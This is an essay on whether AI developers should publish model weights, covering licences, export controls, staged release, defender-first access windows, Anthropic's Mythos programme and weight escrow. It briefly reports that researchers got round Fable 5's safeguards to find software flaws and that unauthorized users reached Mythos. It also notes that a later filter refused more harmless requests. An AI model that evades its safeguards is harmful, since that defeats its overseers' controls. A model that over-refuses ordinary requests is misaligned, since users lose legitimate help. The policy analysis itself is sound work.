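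The industry letter that Microsoft and other companies signed in July 2026 argues that open weights help assure customers they won't be locked into a single provider. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 made such assurance more attractive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under the permissive MIT licence and advertised its "borderless access". The paper regards this as a response to the order. Z.ai can hardly have prepared the model overnight, though it could have changed its advertising.

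In Farrell and Gallini's model, a monopolist gives up some control because it expects to earn more. Their result doesn't show that a company would give up control when doing so costs it money, which preventing a monopoly might require.

### What the developer has promised

The Apache 2.0 licence gives users a perpetual and irrevocable right to use and modify the released version, as long as they follow its terms. A dissident may need only the file, but a hospital also needs that right because it won't run software unlawfully. The licence binds the developer, but a later government could still outlaw the model, and law-abiding users would then have to stop using it even though copies survived.

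Some developers make a weaker commitment. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets separate terms for large hosting companies, which leaves Moonshot some control over the firms best placed to act as second suppliers.

None of these licences obliges a developer to publish its next model. Intel's customers faced this problem in the 1980s. Intel had licensed a rival, AMD, to make its processors, partly because IBM wanted a second supplier for its personal computer. When Intel launched the 386 in 1985, it refused to share the design with AMD, which didn't sell its own version until 1991. AMD could still make the older chips, but they mattered less each year.

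AI developers have changed their policies repeatedly. Chatham House recounts that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, kept the next two generations closed, and wrote in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight model since GPT-2. State of AI puts its reasoning performance close to that of OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Anyone can keep using gpt-oss, but OpenAI's frontier models have remained closed.

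Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declared in July 2024 that open source was the way forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, and in July 2026 the company signed the industry letter, which doesn't oblige it to publish anything. Mistral, a French company that also signed, started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024, and published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. In 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

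These companies have moved both toward and away from openness, so a company's present policy is a poor guide to what it will publish in two years. Siegel (2026) calls such releases "a courtesy, not a commitment" in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*.

A developer's government can also prevent the next release. In July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference audience to encourage open source. Nine days earlier, Reuters had revealed that the Commerce Ministry was talking with leading developers about limits on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Draft export rules followed in October, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights.

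China's draft export controls would require a licence to export the weights of a model that reaches 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk explains that technology already public is exempt, which gives developers a reason to release new models before the rules become final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministry also said foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through websites and apps. If the final rules keep this distinction, they will restrict the export of weights, which a supplier can't take back, while permitting access to online services that the supplier can cut off.

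A contract or law could cover future models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust exemption that would let American laboratories cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This commitment would be firmer than a statement of principle, because a laboratory could lose the exemption if it stopped publishing. Congress could still repeal the arrangement, so it would be less permanent than the release of a model, which can't be undone once people have downloaded the weights.

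### How far a release spreads power

Chatham House argues that only decentralised access to AI can reduce the risk of concentrated power. The evidence for this is strongest among companies that run models or build products on them. Any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute says competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

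*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026. Its customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so the figure may overstate how much competition open weights create elsewhere. But it also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.

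Open weights also help people build new models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 from scratch, and four did both.

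These builders keep the models they have downloaded, but many rely on others for better ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Rakuten could keep using and improving V3, but it would need another source for a much stronger base model. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A Lawfare article compares such dependence to Ethiopia's reliance on a Chinese supplier for its telephone network, where the country needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position.

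Building a successor takes much more than the old weights, and Siegel notes that even developers praised for openness withhold their training code and data. Chips are another obstacle. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, although distillation can bring it within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, even a country with many excellent open-weight labs can still depend on foreign hardware.

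In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue more broadly that even the most open AI doesn't by itself create competition, because a few companies own the computing power, the data and the development tools. Chatham House cites Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch, two free toolkits for building AI, as examples of openness, but Widder and colleagues argue that such toolkits also let their owners influence how everyone else builds AI. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise considers it uncertain how open release affects the markets for computing power and the most advanced models.

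Open release could reduce the number of companies building frontier models, leaving very little competition to build the best ones even if competition to run them is fierce. In the hypothetical market described earlier, customers paid $60 billion a year beyond running costs and each developer had to spend $10 billion to keep up, so six could survive. If free models forced prices down enough to cut that $60 billion to $30 billion, only three could survive, though developers with other income, such as Meta's advertising revenue, might stay at the frontier anyway.

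### How much of the risk a release must remove

In the numerical example, with a 25% risk of entrenchment, publishing now was worth 12 and waiting was worth 3.35. That comparison assumed that publishing removes the whole risk. If a chance *e* of entrenchment remains after publication, and we leave out the links between the two mistakes, publishing is worth 12 − 100*e*. This is more than 3.35 only if *e* is below about 8.7%, so publishing has to remove about two-thirds of the risk to be better than waiting. If it removed only half, publishing would be worth −0.5, and waiting would be better.

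| Risk of entrenchment if the developer waits | Value of waiting | Publishing is better if the remaining risk is below | Share of the risk publishing must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.2 | 1.8% | 91% |
| 25% | 3.35 | 8.7% | 65% |
| 40% | −17.3 | 29.3% | 27% |

The greater the risk of waiting, the smaller the share of that risk a release has to remove. If the risk is 40%, removing just over a quarter of it is enough.

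Whether a release could remove two-thirds of the risk depends on where the risk comes from. If a company threatened to become entrenched only because nobody else had a comparable model, publication might remove nearly all of the risk. But the governing party in the earlier example also controls the police, the cameras and the citizens' records. Publishing the weights would give newspapers and opposition parties the same model, if they could afford to run it, but the governing party would keep its other advantages. Suppose that 15 of the 25 percentage points come from exclusive use of the model and 10 from everything else. Publication then leaves a 10% risk and is worth 2, so waiting is better.

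The protection also fades, because a published model remains available but may be too weak within a year or two to restrain whoever has the newest one. After that, protection depends on further releases that nobody has promised. Autocrats abroad who could never have trained the model also get the weights, so a release that disperses power in one country could help entrench a ruler in another.

### If the model proves harmful

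Schelling's buyer can't raise his offer even if he learns that the seller does need $17,000, so both lose a deal they would have wanted. Publishing weights has the same drawback, with far more at stake. If researchers discover that a published model can guide a pandemic attack, an elected government with almost everyone's support can't take it back any more than a tyrant could. Better tests before release would help, but The Wire China points out that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements may be wrong, and a model that passes by mistake spreads worldwide.

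This is most likely to happen where the commitment looks most valuable. A model that could help its owner dominate a country, for instance by breaking into any network, would also help criminals who downloaded it. The numerical example treats these two dangers as unrelated. Suppose instead that only a dangerous model can entrench its holder, while the overall risk of entrenchment stays at 25%. A safe model then always reaches the public after the tests, so waiting is worth 12.8 (37.8 − 25), slightly more than the 12 from publishing now, even if publication completely removes the risk of entrenchment.

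## Interim measures that keep both corrections possible

A developer can take a middle course between publishing a model's weights for good and keeping them closed indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only as they demonstrate its safety. Several measures could preserve, for a while, the option to either restrict or open a model later, but each has drawbacks and can fail.

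### Staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only its smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey. In the meantime, researchers could study how people used the smaller versions, and OpenAI could have stopped at any stage.

Staging keeps both corrections possible for versions the developer hasn't yet published, but a version can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Honest users also have to wait longer. Staging fails if the early versions reveal little about the dangers of the later ones, or if somebody else publishes an equivalent first. In August 2019 two researchers at Brown University released their own copy of the largest GPT-2, so OpenAI was keeping very little from the public by delaying its own final release. Open-weight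 models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so a nine-month schedule could easily fail in the same way.

A developer can also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot left only 11 days between these steps for Kimi K3, which was too little time to learn much from users. Under an adaptive speed limit, a regulator would let the developer take each step only when the evidence supported it.

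### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether a model could be safer to publish if it never learned certain facts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text about dangerous biology. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

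Filtering makes a release less harmful without requiring anyone to keep control of the model, so it reduces both risks. But it can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and users can still supply the missing facts in a prompt. The evidence also comes from models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology.

Filtering is less promising against hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement for Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. A developer could hardly filter out that skill and still have a useful programming model.

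### When a head start for defenders works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a model before the public does. The developer can still cancel publication during the window, and a fixed closing date limits how long the defenders' privilege lasts. Commey's model compares this policy with three others:

- controlled access, where the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it
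- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate publication with almost no safeguards

Commey's model covers sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders. Under restriction, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for substitutes. In the baseline, these adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find one (a rate of 0.95 a year), and defenders take about 1.43 years (0.70 a year).

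Access from time *t* onwards is worth e^(−*rt*)/*r* discounted years, where *r* is the discount rate. For a group that finds substitutes at rate *x*, the average value is *x*/(*r*(*x* + *r*)). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90. This average always rises with *x*, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

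Publication isn't necessarily better. After one year, it raises the chance that a defender has the capability by about 50 percentage points and the chance that an adversary has it by about 39, but it raises the chance for an opportunistic attacker with no other source by nearly 100. And if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability as to defenders'.

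For a window to work, the selected defenders must finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the defenders' deployment rate, *s* the adversaries' substitution rate and *T* the length of the window. The chance that defenders finish around time *t* while adversaries are still searching is proportional to *m*e^(−*mt*) × e^(−*st*). Adding this up from zero to *T* gives

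***m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*)).**

Suppose defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5), adversaries need three months (*s* = 4) and the window lasts one year. The defenders have about an 11% chance of deploying in time. Even an unlimited window would barely raise this chance, because adversaries would usually finish first. With Commey's baseline rates (*m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95), the chance with a one-year window is about 70%. A developer who wants a window to succeed should therefore help defenders deploy faster before making the window longer.

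Commey also ran the full comparison on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy did best in each.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best, main ranges | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Published weights with minimal safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

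These shares depend on which values Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time.

Commey's baseline includes a one-off loss for the irreversibility of publishing weights, but sets the equivalent loss for controlled access, which would include political capture, at zero. When he varies that loss, the share of combinations in which controlled access comes out ahead falls from 25.8% in the lowest quarter of the range to 12.7% in the highest. Anyone who takes entrenchment seriously should therefore set this loss above zero.

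### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make this model generally available, though it hoped to offer similar models once it had stronger safeguards. The programme therefore gave defenders a head start, but without the fixed end date assumed in Commey's model.

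Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to the first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By contrast, companies using a weaker Anthropic model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

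In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected to the lack of detail. Anthropic had already answered some of this by pointing out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that the programme was only six weeks old, and that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. These are good reasons for a delay, but the delay meant that outsiders could not yet check most of the claimed benefit.

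On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If adversaries also needed 6 to 12 months on average to get a substitute, *s* would be between 1 and 2. In a one-year window, defenders would then have a 67% to 79% chance of deploying in time if they needed three months on average, but only a 32% to 43% chance if they needed a year. The programme probably helped a company with a large security team much more than it helped a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital.

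A few members of a private online forum also gained unauthorized access to the model on the day it was announced, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), though they reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Because the model was hosted, the company could cut off such users once it identified them.

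### Who decided, and who could object

Anthropic chose the first users itself. Organisations then spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the company denied this. The June expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed, and Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government on it.

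The government's role became more formal with the successor models. A June letter from officials led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific explanation. The company later learned more about the cause: Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

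Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers but did not mention Fable in its letter. The filter Anthropic added before Fable's return also blocked harmless requests more often.

Fable's return within three weeks shows that a mistaken restriction on a hosted model can be corrected quickly. But this correction came from talks between the company and the government, and most of the people who lost access had no way to take part. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent and fair process set by law.

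A right of appeal would let excluded users challenge such decisions. It would protect later opening, while the host could still withdraw the model from people who misused it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October, lets a rejected applicant apply again after seven days, but the same company decides the new application. A real appeal would go to somebody with no stake in the outcome. The company aims to decide on basic defensive access within two days and on access for authorised attack testing within two weeks. It reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

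An appeal also has to be fast. Hugging Face needed help while investigating an attack, when even two days could have been too long. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces, secure logs and a review afterwards. This would cost money, and an attacker who stole a responder's credentials might get the same access.

### Expiry dates and divided authority

If a government creates a body to control access, it can make the body's powers expire unless legislators renew them. This makes it easier to open access later, because opponents only have to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal. In the formula, a 90% chance of renewal each year gives a recovery rate of 10%. If the chance is 99%, the recovery rate is 1%, and at a 2% discount rate the yearly part of the loss is four times as large.

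Renewal easily becomes routine when the holder of a power also renews it. For more than four decades, American presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Someone other than the holder should therefore decide on renewal. Every licence should also end when the law it was issued under does, unlike the surveillance approvals that outlasted Section 702. Expiry dates also carry the opposite risk, that legislators let a necessary restriction lapse because of an unrelated quarrel.

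Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to misuse the power to approve or block a model's release. Suppose five custodians vote on whether to release a model. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release, and the same chance of wrongly blocking a safe one.

| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
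|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | under 0.01% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | under 0.01% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity lets any one custodian keep the model closed. A majority rule guards against both errors, although the decision takes longer and costs more. The low figures also depend on the custodians being independent. If one government can appoint or threaten all five, they may fail together.

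### Putting the weights in escrow

Software customers sometimes ask a supplier to leave its source code with a third party, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit encrypted model weights with independent custodians. The custodians would have to publish the weights, even if the developer refused, on a set date or after a stated event, such as a court finding that the developer had abused its control. Until then, the public would have no copy, so people could still restrict the model.

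The custodians could publish each model on the set date unless independent testers found a danger defined in advance. With only a date, they would publish dangerous models along with safe ones. An objection should also expire, so that testers need fresh evidence to renew it.

Özcan and colleagues instead suggest releasing the weights of some advanced models only to verified users. This would give a defender a copy that no supplier could switch off, but every copy could leak. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% yearly chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 87%. Escrow with a few custodians exposes far fewer copies.

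In the running example, publishing now was worth −3 and waiting without escrow was worth −4.75. Suppose escrow uses up 3 units of value but cuts the entrenchment risk from 25% to 5%, while the leak risk stays at 20%. Waiting without leaks would then be worth 37.8 − 137.8 × 0.05, or about 30.9. Subtracting 8.1 for leaks and 3 for escrow leaves about 19.8.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | −3 |
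| Wait without escrow | −4.75 |
| Wait with escrow that works | 19.8 |
| Wait with escrow that fails | −7.75 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumed fall in entrenchment risk. If the escrow fails, the developer has paid for it and is no safer. Escrow is better than publishing now if it has at least a 17% chance of working, or at least a 36% chance if a failed escrow would also double the risk of a leak. The example also assumes that tests identify every dangerous model.

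The escrow could fail in several ways. A government that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 could probably also stop a foreign custodian from receiving a model, and it could order custodians at home not to publish. The deposited model could be obsolete by the time the custodians release it, unless the developer has to deposit each new one. The custodians might also be unable to decrypt the file or be missing essential software.

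### When a measure is reversible

A measure should count as reversible only if all of these are true:

- The developer can still withdraw the model, because nobody outside its control, or the custodians', has the weights.
- The restriction ends on a stated date unless somebody other than its beneficiary renews it.
- The holder must open the model when evidence meets a standard written beforehand.
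- Excluded users can appeal to an independent body that decides quickly enough to help them.
- No single company or government can overrule everyone responsible for the decision.
- People have rehearsed both withdrawing the model and releasing it, and can do either faster than the harm becomes permanent.

Anthropic's October programme largely meets the first condition, since people use the models through hosted services. It is weaker on independence, because the company and the US government decide who gets the highest level of access, and both could benefit from excluding others.
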